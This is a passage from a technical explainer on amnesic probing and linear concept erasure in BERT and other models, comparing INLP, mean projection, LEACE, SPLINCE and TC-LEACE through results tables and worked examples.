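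| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Named entity | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
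| Phrase start | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| Phrase end | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

There is good evidence that the model uses coarse parts of speech. Erasing them lowers accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowers it by fewer than five. Restoring the labels brings accuracy back to the level of intact vectors with added labels. Named entities show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a loss of 11 points from erasure and 1.4 from random removal.

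Phrase boundaries show the clearest difference between what a probe can extract and what BERT uses. Linear probes predict them with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing them improves BERT's word prediction by 0.2 or 0.3 points. The erasure also hardly changes BERT's word probabilities, with a KL divergence between before and after of 0.01, the same as for random removal. For coarse parts of speech, the divergence is 3.21, compared with 0.36 for random removal. Elazar and colleagues conclude that phrase boundaries slightly harm word prediction in the last layer, but such a small improvement is weak evidence for that. They also suggest that BERT uses the boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them in the last one, which is consistent with the result.

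The largest drop in the table, from erasing dependency labels, is the hardest to interpret. Accuracy falls to 7.05%, but the erasure removes 738 of 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions reduces accuracy to 12.31%. Random removal therefore accounts for 82 of the 87 points lost. Elazar and colleagues describe the random controls as substantially better than the erased versions. This is true for fine and coarse parts of speech, but hardly for dependency labels, where the gap is five points. Restoring the labels also brings accuracy back to only 73.78%, so the erasure removed a good deal besides dependency labels, which they attribute partly to the large number of directions removed.

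The results for fine part-of-speech tags fall in between. Erasing the tags lowers accuracy by 82 points, while removing random directions lowers it by 38. Restoring the tags brings accuracy to 92.68%, compared with 97.26% for coarse tags. A fine tag such as "plural noun" implies the coarse tag "noun", so restoring fine tags should help at least as much. The lower accuracy suggests that removing 585 directions also destroyed other information.

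### Does probe accuracy predict importance?

Elazar and colleagues report that a probe's accuracy on a property does not correlate with the property's importance for word prediction. They give a Spearman rank correlation of 8.5 with a p-value of 0.871. Rank correlations cannot exceed 1, so the 8.5 is evidently 0.085 multiplied by 100. This result is one of their main reasons for concluding that high probing accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

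The correlation is computed from only six properties. With so few, it would have to be about 0.89 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

The relation between probe accuracy and importance also depends on how one measures importance. If importance is the total loss of accuracy, dependency labels rank first, although they have the lowest probe accuracy. But removing random directions causes most of the same loss. If importance is the loss beyond this random control, fine parts of speech rank first, dependency labels drop to fourth, and the correlation with probe accuracy becomes about 0.58. With only six properties, this correlation is not significant either, so it remains unclear whether probe accuracy predicts importance.

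Elazar and colleagues decline to claim that one property matters more than another, because the erasures removed very different numbers of directions, from 22 to 738. But a rank correlation with importance requires that comparison. The phrase boundaries better support their conclusion, which needs only one counterexample.

### Results when the word is hidden

BERT was trained mostly to predict hidden words, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each target word replaced by a mask. The output layer must then predict the word from its context. Before any property is removed, its accuracy is 56.98% on the first corpus and 57.71% on the second, lower than when the target words were visible.

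| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.19% | 820 | 4.67% | 4.67% | 20.46% |
| Part of speech, fine | 78.32% | 675 | 6.01% | 24.69% | 59.51% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 84.40% | 240 | 33.28% | 54.55% | 66.49% |
| Named entity | 90.68% | 95 | 48.39% | 56.88% | 60.35% |
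| Phrase start | 85.53% | 35 | 56.89% | 57.46% | 60.97% |
| Phrase end | 83.21% | 52 | 56.19% | 57.27% | 60.80% |

Erasing coarse parts of speech lowers performance by 24 points, compared with two for random removal, which is again good evidence that BERT uses them. Erasing phrase boundaries now has a small effect too, lowering performance by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, in both cases more than random removal does. The output layer may depend on them slightly when the word is hidden.

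By Elazar and colleagues' criterion, erasing dependency labels gives no evidence that BERT uses them to predict hidden words, because the erasure and the random control produce the same accuracy (4.67%) and the same KL divergence (7.77). The table lists 820 directions, which is the number of rounds (20) multiplied by the number of labels (41). The vectors have only 768 dimensions, so some of these directions must overlap. Random directions hardly ever overlap in this way, so 820 of them fill the whole space, and the random control turns every vector into zeros. BERT then gives the same answer for every word, and 4.67% is presumably how often that answer is right.

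They also measured word prediction after every round of INLP, including the early rounds, when many dimensions were left. Accuracy fell faster when they removed the learned directions than when they removed random ones. This is some evidence that BERT uses dependency labels, although the early rounds had not fully erased them.

The restoration control is harder to interpret when the word is hidden, because BERT cannot be certain of the word's part of speech. A linear probe gets the coarse tag wrong 16% of the time. Restoring the correct tag therefore adds new information, which is why accuracy with the coarse tags restored is almost ten points above the original 56.98%. This higher accuracy does not prove that nothing else is missing. Elazar and colleagues accept that the recovery is incomplete for fine tags. The 20.46% for dependency labels is probably about what an output layer can achieve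 from a word's dependency label alone.

### A second run of the experiment

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on BERT for the three properties whose data they could obtain. Most of their INLP runs needed more rounds than the original runs, which they attribute to chance factors such as the probes' starting weights. The table shows their word prediction results.

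| Property | Target word | Directions removed | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | Visible | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Part of speech, fine | Visible | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| Part of speech, coarse | Visible | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| Dependency label | Hidden | 738 | 16.96% | 9.24% |
| Part of speech, fine | Hidden | 900 | 13.94% | 4.67% |
| Part of speech, coarse | Hidden | 240 | 33.29% | 54.29% |

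In the new run, only coarse parts of speech still pass the test. For fine parts of speech and dependencies, random removal does more damage than erasure. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say they did not reproduce the finding for fine parts of speech, but they count the dependency result as reproduced because accuracy is extremely low in every condition in both studies. That seems generous, since erasure did more damage than random removal in the original study and less in the new run.

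They also measured the rank of the test vectors, which is the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary, and this helps explain the reversal. Erasing dependency labels with 779 nominal directions lowered the rank from 739 to 110, whereas removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves nothing. The same 4.67% appears in both conditions with more than 768 random directions, as it did for Elazar and colleagues.

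The random control does not really match the erasure when the number of directions is this large. It removes more because random directions, unlike INLP's, do not overlap. This makes the test stricter than intended. A property such as coarse part of speech passes despite the mismatch, but a property that fails might have passed against a control with the same remaining rank. With 240 directions, many dimensions remain in the vectors after either procedure, and the two studies agree in that case.

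Newer methods avoid most of this problem by removing far fewer directions. For example, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender.

### Which words depend on part of speech?

The loss in accuracy differs greatly from the average for some kinds of words. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information with the target word hidden, then measured word-prediction accuracy separately for each part of speech. In the table, a negative loss means accuracy rose.

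| Class of the hidden word | Original | After erasure | Points lost to erasure | Points lost to random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 96.40% | 18.74% | 77.66 | 0.69 |
| Conjunction | 78.01% | 4.28% | 73.73 | 5.07 |
| Determiner | 82.29% | 16.64% | 65.66 | −1.24 |
| Pronoun | 70.29% | 33.23% | 37.06 | 8.36 |
| Adposition | 73.80% | 37.86% | 35.93 | 1.59 |
| Adjective | 46.41% | 34.56% | 11.85 | 3.78 |
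| Verb | 46.72% | 34.99% | 11.73 | 1.87 |
| Noun | 42.91% | 34.26% | 8.65 | 3.97 |
| Numeral | 40.32% | 33.41% | 6.91 | 0.13 |

Determiners, such as "the" and "this", lose 65.66 points, while nouns lose 8.65, of which random removal accounts for almost four. This makes sense because English has only a few dozen determiners, so identifying the next word as a determiner leaves few candidates. There are many thousands of nouns, and choosing the right one depends mostly on the topic of the sentence.

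The errors fit this explanation. After the erasure, BERT often put a content word where a function word belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and", or "final" instead of "a". Elazar and colleagues ran an automatic tagger on BERT's guesses for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The number of guesses that were nouns or verbs rose from 200 before the erasure to 3,982 after it. This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because these are the specific errors one would expect from a model that has lost information about parts of speech.

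They then erased one distinction at a time, such as determiners against all other words, using 60 rounds for each so that the results are comparable. Overall accuracy fell by 5.94 points for determiners, 3.86 for punctuation and 3.58 for adpositions, but by only 1.19 for nouns and 1.03 for adjectives. Random removal lowered accuracy by up to 0.92 points, so BERT can do almost as well without a linear distinction between nouns and other words. But accuracy is averaged over all words, so erasing the distinction for a rare class could not have lowered it much. For particles, which lost the most in the previous test, overall accuracy fell by 1.72 points.

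### What later layers can rebuild

In the experiments so far, Elazar and colleagues erased a property after BERT's last layer, so only the output layer used the edited vectors. They also erased properties from earlier layers, let the remaining layers run as usual, and trained new probes on the later layers to see whether the property had returned.

Later layers often recovered the erased property. When the word was visible, erasing coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Erasing them from a higher layer lowered the scores by 17 to 46 points. INLP guarantees at most that no linear probe can find the property, and BERT's layers are nonlinear, so they can recover the part of speech from the remaining information. If the word is visible, its identity is usually enough.

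When the word was hidden, the pattern reversed, and parts of speech were harder to recover after erasure from the lower layers. After erasure from the second layer, probes on all later layers scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, not far above the 31.76% achieved by always guessing the most common part of speech. Elazar and colleagues leave open what the difference means. Perhaps BERT has to infer a hidden word's part of speech from its context, and does some of this in early layers without repeating it later.

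If erasing a property from layer 3 does not impair word prediction, the model may not use the property, or a later layer may have rebuilt it. Probes on later layers help distinguish these cases, but only if the property is rebuilt in a linear form.

### The disagreement over BERT's "pipeline"

These experiments are also relevant to an influential account of how BERT works. Older language software processed text in a fixed sequence of steps, including tagging parts of speech, parsing sentences and working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers represent these steps in much the same order.

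They based this on two measurements. For the first, they trained a series of probes, each of which could use all the layers up to layer ℓ, and recorded the gain Δ(ℓ) that came from adding that layer. They summarised the gains as an expected layer,

Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ),

leaving out layer 0, which holds the context-free vectors. If layers 1, 2 and 3 add six points, three points and one point, the expected layer is (6 + 6 + 3) / 10 = 1.5. For the second measurement, they let a probe use a weighted sum of all layers and recorded which layers received the most weight. By both measures, information about parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT's lower layers identified Toronto as a city, and only later ones identified it as a sports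 team.

Elazar and colleagues erased properties from each layer in turn and measured the effect on word prediction, relative to the random control. When the word was visible, erasing coarse parts of speech had the largest effect at layer 11 of 12, a loss of 40.99 points, even though probes could predict them with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Erasing named entities also had the largest effect at layer 11, a loss of 31.09 points. They conclude that their results agree with the pipeline account on named entities but contradict it on parts of speech, which the account places in the early layers.

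Part of this may be a side effect of the method. Erasing information at a lower layer leaves BERT more layers in which to rebuild it, and the probes on later layers showed that it does so. Erasure will then look most harmful near the top, no matter where BERT first works out the part of speech. Recovery can't be the whole explanation, because erasure did more damage at layer 11 than the 27.73 points at the last layer, where BERT has no chance to recover.

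When the word is hidden, parts of speech matter most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, named entities at layer 4, and phrase boundaries between layers 5 and 7. This order is closer to the pipeline's than the results for visible words, at least in placing parts of speech before phrases, and it comes from the task on which BERT mostly trained. Probing results still differ, since probes can accurately predict a hidden word's part of speech only towards the last layers. Elazar and colleagues compare their results with the pipeline account only for visible words, because Tenney and colleagues ran BERT with the words visible.

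The two studies measure different things. A probe's gain shows where a property becomes easier to extract, while erasure shows where later computation depends on it. Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used" and recommended combining probes with tests of behaviour.

### Measuring how well an erasure worked

An ideal erasure would remove the property entirely and leave everything else in the vector unchanged. Elazar and colleagues call the first requirement completeness and the second selectivity, which is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity. Elazar and colleagues doubt that any method can fully meet both, because a network may not represent part of speech separately from other properties of the text.

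Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) turned the two requirements into scores in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They train validation probes on separate data from the probes that guide the erasure, one for the target property and one for each property that should stay the same. After a perfect erasure, the validation probe for the target should have no preference between its k labels and give each a probability of 1/k. For a single vector,

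completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ(probe's output, uniform distribution),

where δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the target is whether a noun is singular or plural, and the validation probe still gives "singular" a probability of 90% after the erasure. The distance from 50–50 is 0.4, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

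For any other property,

intervention selectivity = 1 − δ(output after, output before) / m,

where m is the largest distance possible given the original output. If the probabilities for the other property were 80% and 20% before the erasure and 60% and 40% afterwards, the distance is 0.2, m is 0.8, and selectivity is 0.75. An intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity and usually low completeness, so neither score means much alone. Canby and colleagues combine them into a reliability score, their harmonic mean.

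One test of INLP used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT fills the gap with either "locks" or "lock". The target property was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). In BERT's last layer, the most reliable setting of INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, so by these measures it left most of the target property in place and still disturbed the other one.

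The low completeness score may arise partly because the validation probes are trained on intact vectors, in which every subject is either singular or plural, but are then applied to vectors from which INLP has removed that distinction. No English sentence produces such a vector, so a probe may make a confident prediction even when the vector retains little information about number. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation and see it as a problem with the idea of erasing a property, not only with INLP.

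## Can a property be erased without erasing anything else?

INLP removes hundreds of directions from BERT's vectors to erase parts of speech, even though there are at most 45 tags. Two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, remove no more directions than there are labels. They do much less damage, but they still change what the vectors encode about any property correlated with the erased one.

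### Why INLP removes too much

In the two-dimensional example, nouns and verbs have the same average y, but the best linear probe still uses y to cancel some of the noise in x, scoring each word by 2x − y. INLP treats the probe's weight vector, (2, −1), as the direction that encodes the property and removes that direction. This turns the vector (x, y) into (0.2x + 0.4y, 0.4x + 0.8y).

Suppose a model uses only the second number. Before the edit, that number is y, which has the same average for nouns and verbs. After the first round, it is 0.4x + 0.8y, which averages 0.4 for nouns and −0.4 for verbs. The model's output now depends on the distinction INLP was supposed to remove. The second round sets both numbers to zero, which removes all the information the model was using.

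Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use other features even when the property has its own coordinates, separate from everything else, and these alone are enough to label every word correctly. The probe is trained to maximise its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples. It will put weight on other features whenever they separate the labels among the examples nearest the boundary.

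For example, let g be a number that encodes a person's gender and p a number that encodes their profession. Two men have the vectors (g, p) = (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two women have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the sign of g gets the gender of all four right, with a margin of 1. A probe that uses the sign of g + p is also right for all four but has a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41, so training tends to produce it. Removing the g + p direction turns the men's vectors into (0, 0) and (2, −2), and the women's into (0, 0) and (−2, 2). The two vectors at (0, 0) no longer encode profession or gender, while the other two still show gender in the sign of g.

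Later rounds cannot undo this mixing. They usually shorten the vectors further, and Kumar and colleagues show that enough rounds can leave only zeros.

### INLP on classifiers that do not use the property

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on "clean" classifiers, each trained only on examples with a single value of the property being erased, so that the property could not help it. They froze each classifier and ran INLP on its representations. An ideal erasure would leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

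The experiments used three real datasets and an artificial one. In MultiNLI, the classifier had to detect contradictions, and the property to be erased was whether the hypothesis contained a negation word such as "nobody". In one Twitter dataset, it had to detect mentions of other users, and the property was the author's gender. In another, it had to judge sentiment, and the property was the author's race. In the artificial dataset, it had to detect number words, and the property was sentence length. The experiments also varied how often the task label and the property agreed in the data given to INLP, from 50% (no correlation) to 100%.

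In the artificial dataset, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, at every degree of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, INLP also reduced the classifier to guessing, except when the labels were uncorrelated. On the Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy drops does not solve the problem. In the artificial dataset, Kumar and colleagues changed sentence length directly and measured how much the classifier's output probability moved. With 80% agreement between the labels, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing the length moved the probability by about 25 percentage points, more than in the original classifier.

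They also tested adversarial removal, which trains a network so that a second classifier cannot predict the property. On MultiNLI, this reduced but did not end the network's reliance on negation words, and on the other datasets it made no significant difference. It even made a clean MultiNLI classifier start to use negation words. They recommend checking that any removal method does not turn a classifier that ignores a property into one that relies on it.

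Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that the clean classifiers use the property. Their description of the method omits its two controls, but these might not have prevented the error. Removing a few dozen random directions from a vector with hundreds of dimensions does little damage, so erasing the property would still look more harmful than the random control. The restoration control is more likely to reveal the error, because restoring an author's gender does not bring back lost information about sentiment. But if the two labels agree 80% of the time, a retrained classifier can reach 80% accuracy from the restored label alone, which could be mistaken for recovery.

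### Mean projection

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* proposed mean projection, which does not train a probe. With two labels, it takes the average vector for each label and removes the direction d that runs from one average to the other:

h − (d·h / d·d) d.

In the example, the averages are (1, 0) for nouns and (−1, 0) for verbs, so d is (2, 0) and the new vector is (0, y). Nouns and verbs now have the same average, and no linear probe can tell them apart.

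Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* the general result that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every label has the same average vector.

One half of the proof shows that a linear probe can't do better than a constant guess if all classes have the same average vector. The probe's score for a class's average vector is the average of its scores for the examples in that class. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, its average loss on the class is therefore at least as high as its loss on the average vector. Since that vector is the same for every class, the probe can do no better than if it gave every example the same scores. The other half shows that if the averages differ, some linear probe has a lower cross-entropy than any constant guess.

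The same condition can be expressed as a covariance. If zⱼ is 1 for words with label j and 0 for all others, then

Cov(hᵢ, zⱼ) = P(zⱼ = 1) × (average of hᵢ for label j − overall average of hᵢ).

Every label has the same average vector exactly when the covariance between the vectors and each label is zero. An edit that replaces each vector h with Ph + b therefore defeats linear probes exactly when the matrix P maps each of these covariances to zero. With two labels, this means Pd = 0, where d is the difference between their average vectors.

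### LEACE makes the smallest change

Many edits satisfy this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. Its general formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺ΠW(h − μ),

where μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W "whitens" the vectors, meaning that it rescales them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. Π picks out the part of the whitened vector that lies in the directions correlated with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With two labels and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

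r(h) = h − [d·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / d·Σ⁻¹d] d.

LEACE moves each vector along d, as mean projection does, but by a different distance. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that the two methods give the same result if the vectors have zero mean and are already whitened.

In the example, x has a variance of 2 across all words, of which 1 comes from the noise within each class and 1 from the difference between the classes. The variance of y is 1 and the covariance is 0.5, so the best linear prediction of x from y is 0.5y. LEACE keeps this part of x and subtracts the rest, x − 0.5y, which gives (0.5y, y).

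| Method | New vector | Mean squared change | Best linear probe | Model that reads only the second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0.2x + 0.4y, 0.4x + 0.8y) | 1.40 | 64.7% | Now depends on x |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3.00 | 50% | Loses everything |
| Mean projection | (0, y) | 2.00 | 50% | Unchanged |
| LEACE | (0.5y, y) | 1.75 | 50% | Unchanged |

LEACE and the first round of INLP both move every vector onto the line through the origin and (1, 2). INLP moves each vector to the nearest point on the line, so the centres of the nouns and verbs land at different points. LEACE moves the vectors parallel to the x-axis, and both centres land at (0, 0). Earlier methods used the nearest point because this changes each vector least for a given line, but Belrose and colleagues point out that it is not generally the best way to erase a property.

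Even LEACE removes more than the difference between nouns and verbs. Its mean squared change to the vectors is 1.75, of which 1.00 comes from that difference and 0.75 from variation among nouns and among verbs. Subtracting each word's class average would lower the mean squared change to 1.00, but it requires knowing every word's label.

### Amnesic probing with mean projection and LEACE

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran amnesic probing on BERT with both methods. With more than two labels, mean projection compares the average vector for each label with the average for all the others, which gives one direction per label. Both methods removed 41 directions for dependency labels, 45 for fine parts of speech and 12 for coarse ones, whereas INLP had removed between 240 and 900.

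The table shows word prediction accuracy after erasure. Before erasure it was 94.12% with the target word visible and 56.98% with it hidden.

| Property | Target word | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | Visible | 8.74% | 79.49% | 86.82% |
| Part of speech, fine | Visible | 14.60% | 65.39% | 70.96% |
| Part of speech, coarse | Visible | 72.95% | 86.87% | 90.18% |
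| Dependency label | Hidden | 16.96% | 44.61% | 48.20% |
| Part of speech, fine | Hidden | 13.94% | 34.20% | 37.60% |
| Part of speech, coarse | Hidden | 33.29% | 48.56% | 50.44% |

All three properties passed the random-direction control with mean projection and LEACE. The smallest loss from erasure was almost four points, while removing the same number of random directions never lowered accuracy by more than half a point. With INLP, only coarse parts of speech passed in the rerun.

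The control is also much easier to pass when it removes so few directions. Class averages tend to differ along directions in which the vectors vary a lot, and a random direction rarely carries as much information. Removing 45 equally important directions unrelated to grammar might do as much damage as erasing fine parts of speech. A stricter control would match both the number of directions and the amount of variation removed.

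The restoration control also gives better results. With the target word visible, giving back the erased labels and retraining the output layer brought accuracy to between 96.58% and 96.83% for both methods and all three properties. After INLP, accuracy reached 87.06% for dependency labels and 92.23% for fine parts of speech. The gains of about 96 points that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report from restoration are misleading, because a technical change to the output layer had lowered the starting accuracy in this test to about 1% or less. The same erasures left accuracy between 65% and 90% in the main experiment.

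New linear probes trained on the vectors after LEACE erasure reached 14.33% accuracy for dependency labels and 16.28% for fine parts of speech, each about three points above the majority guess. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the probe's loss and holds exactly only for the data used to compute the averages.

### Which of the 2021 conclusions survive?

Every method supports the conclusion that BERT's output layer uses coarse parts of speech, but the later estimates of the effect are smaller. When the word was visible, erasing parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points in the original study, 21 in the INLP rerun, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The linear distinction between parts of speech can therefore be removed without most of the original loss.

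The evidence for fine parts of speech is now stronger. They pass the random control with both new methods, and erasing them causes the largest loss whether the word is visible or hidden. Fine tags distinguish singular from plural nouns and present from past verbs, so the output layer may need them to choose between forms such as "dog" and "dogs".

The results for dependency labels change the most. The INLP results were hard to interpret, but mean projection and LEACE give the first clear evidence that the output layer depends on something linearly related to these labels. When the word is visible, performance drops by 14.6 points with mean projection but only 7.3 with LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues call the methods highly comparable, which fits the control results but not these two drops.

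The finding that function words are affected most also holds. Determiners lost 68 points with both methods, while nouns lost 5 with mean projection and gained 1 with LEACE. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 determiners and 117 nouns, so small differences between word classes mean little.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, and they expected little from repeating those experiments. The evidence that BERT's output layer hardly uses phrase boundaries therefore still comes from experiments that used INLP.

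### What nonlinear probes can recover

Giving each class the same average vector stops only linear probes. In the earlier cipher example, nouns and verbs already have the same average vector, so LEACE would change nothing, but an MLP can still recover every label by multiplying the two numbers.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased attributes such as smiling from the vectors that four image networks compute for photographs of faces. A linear probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the images used to compute the erasure. On new images, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network, while MLPs averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

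Linear erasure can leave information in a nonlinear form, and how much this matters for amnesic probing depends on the layers that follow. Several nonlinear layers can multiply two numbers, which a single linear layer cannot do, and BERT's later layers recovered part-of-speech information after INLP had erased it. Belrose and colleagues propose "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer in turn to remove whatever has become linearly readable, though nonlinear information can still pass through.

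### When two properties are correlated

The noun and verb example favours LEACE because the model reads y, whose average is the same for both classes. Suppose instead that a model recognises professors from their biographies and a researcher erases gender. Each vector is (g, p), where g is 1 for men and −1 for women, and p is 1 for professors and −1 for everyone else. Out of 100 people, 40 are male professors, 40 are women in other jobs, 10 are female professors and 10 are men in other jobs.

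The average vector is (1, 0.6) for men and (−1, −0.6) for women, so the direction LEACE has to erase includes part of the profession feature. The edited vector is (0, p − 0.6g).

| Group | People | Second number before | Second number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professors | 40 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Female professors | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Men in other jobs | 10 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Women in other jobs | 40 | −1 | −0.4 |

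Men and women now both average zero, as the theorem requires. But a model that reads only the second number now scores male and female professors differently, which it did not do before. LEACE therefore fails the check that Kumar and colleagues recommend, even though it does not use a probe. The gap between the two largest groups has also shrunk from 2 to 0.8. With some noise in the vectors, the model would confuse those groups more often, and a researcher using amnesic probing could wrongly conclude that the model had been using gender.

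The example also shows why a linear rule can beat guessing after a successful erasure. Predicting "man" whenever the second number is positive is right for 80 of the 100 people. Training with cross-entropy does not find this rule, because the 20 people the rule misclassifies are four times as far from the boundary as the 80 it classifies correctly.

### Preserving information about the task

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed a method, now known as SPLINCE, to protect a chosen property during erasure. It looks for the smallest edit that meets two conditions:

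PΣ_hz = 0 and PΣ_ht = Σ_ht.

Here Σ_hz is the covariance between the vectors and the property to erase, and Σ_ht is their covariance with the task label. LEACE imposes only the first condition. The two conditions cannot both hold if the property and the task vary along the same direction.

In the biography example, SPLINCE multiplies the second number that LEACE leaves by about 1.56, which raises its covariance with profession from 0.64 back to 1. It also sets the first number to 0.6 times this new second number. The mean squared change rises from 1.36 with LEACE to 2.13 with SPLINCE. But SPLINCE also widens the gap between male and female professors, whose second numbers are now about 0.63 and 2.5.

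Both methods keep only multiples of p − 0.6g. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that all methods that erase the same directions lead to the same predictions if a linear layer is retrained after the erasure without a penalty on large weights, because the new layer adjusts its weights to compensate. SPLINCE can lead to different predictions when the layer is frozen, as in amnesic probing.

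They tested it on the last layer of three Llama language models, using sentence beginnings such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual gender score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to erase the stereotype information and preserve the factual gender information. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no influence.

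| Model | Stereotype, original | Stereotype, LEACE | Stereotype, SPLINCE | Fact, original | Fact, LEACE | Fact, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE and LEACE both remove most of the stereotype's influence. Holsteg and colleagues say that SPLINCE increases or preserves the influence of factual gender, but on Llama 3 that influence falls from 19.02 to 13.43. On the Llama 2 models, SPLINCE raises it well above its original level, while LEACE changes it less. A stronger link to factual gender may be welcome in a product, but a researcher testing what a model uses wants everything except the erased property to stay the same.

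SPLINCE would also be hard to apply to ordinary word prediction. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and their covariances with the vectors probably span all 768 dimensions, which would leave no direction free to erase. A researcher would instead have to choose a few properties to protect. Holsteg and colleagues add that the method can distort the vectors considerably and sometimes fails in middle layers.

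Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to separate the two properties before erasing one of them. They measure the overlap by erasing one property with LEACE and recording how much harder the other becomes to predict, then train a transformation of the vectors to reduce that overlap. Applying existing erasers afterwards raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of task label and property a classifier handles worst, by an average of 21.89 points. The erased property remained about as predictable as before. Because the transformation also changes the vectors, the method is more promising for building fair classifiers than for testing a frozen model.

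### Leakage within task groups

In the biography example, someone who knows that a person is a professor can still read their gender from the edited vector, because its second number is 0.4 for male professors and 1.6 for female professors. He and colleagues prove that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable when the two labels are correlated. No edit can then equalise the averages of men and women both overall and within each profession while keeping a linear signal about profession.

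Suppose male and female professors have the same average score a, and men and women in other jobs have the same average score b. In the example, 80% of men and 20% of women are professors, so the overall averages are 0.8a + 0.2b for men and 0.2a + 0.8b for women. These averages are equal only if a equals b, in which case the score no longer distinguishes professors from other people on average. The proof also applies to SPLINCE, because it equalises the overall averages and keeps the task signal.

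He and colleagues therefore propose TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages only within each task group. In the example, TC-LEACE gives (0.6p, p), which keeps profession intact and reveals no more about gender than profession does. Men and women still have different averages overall, so a linear probe can predict gender with 80% accuracy.

The comparison used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube but only 11% of those without one. The table shows AUROCs. The tube probes were scored only on pairs of images with the same diagnosis.

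| Probe | Original vectors | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis, linear or MLP | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

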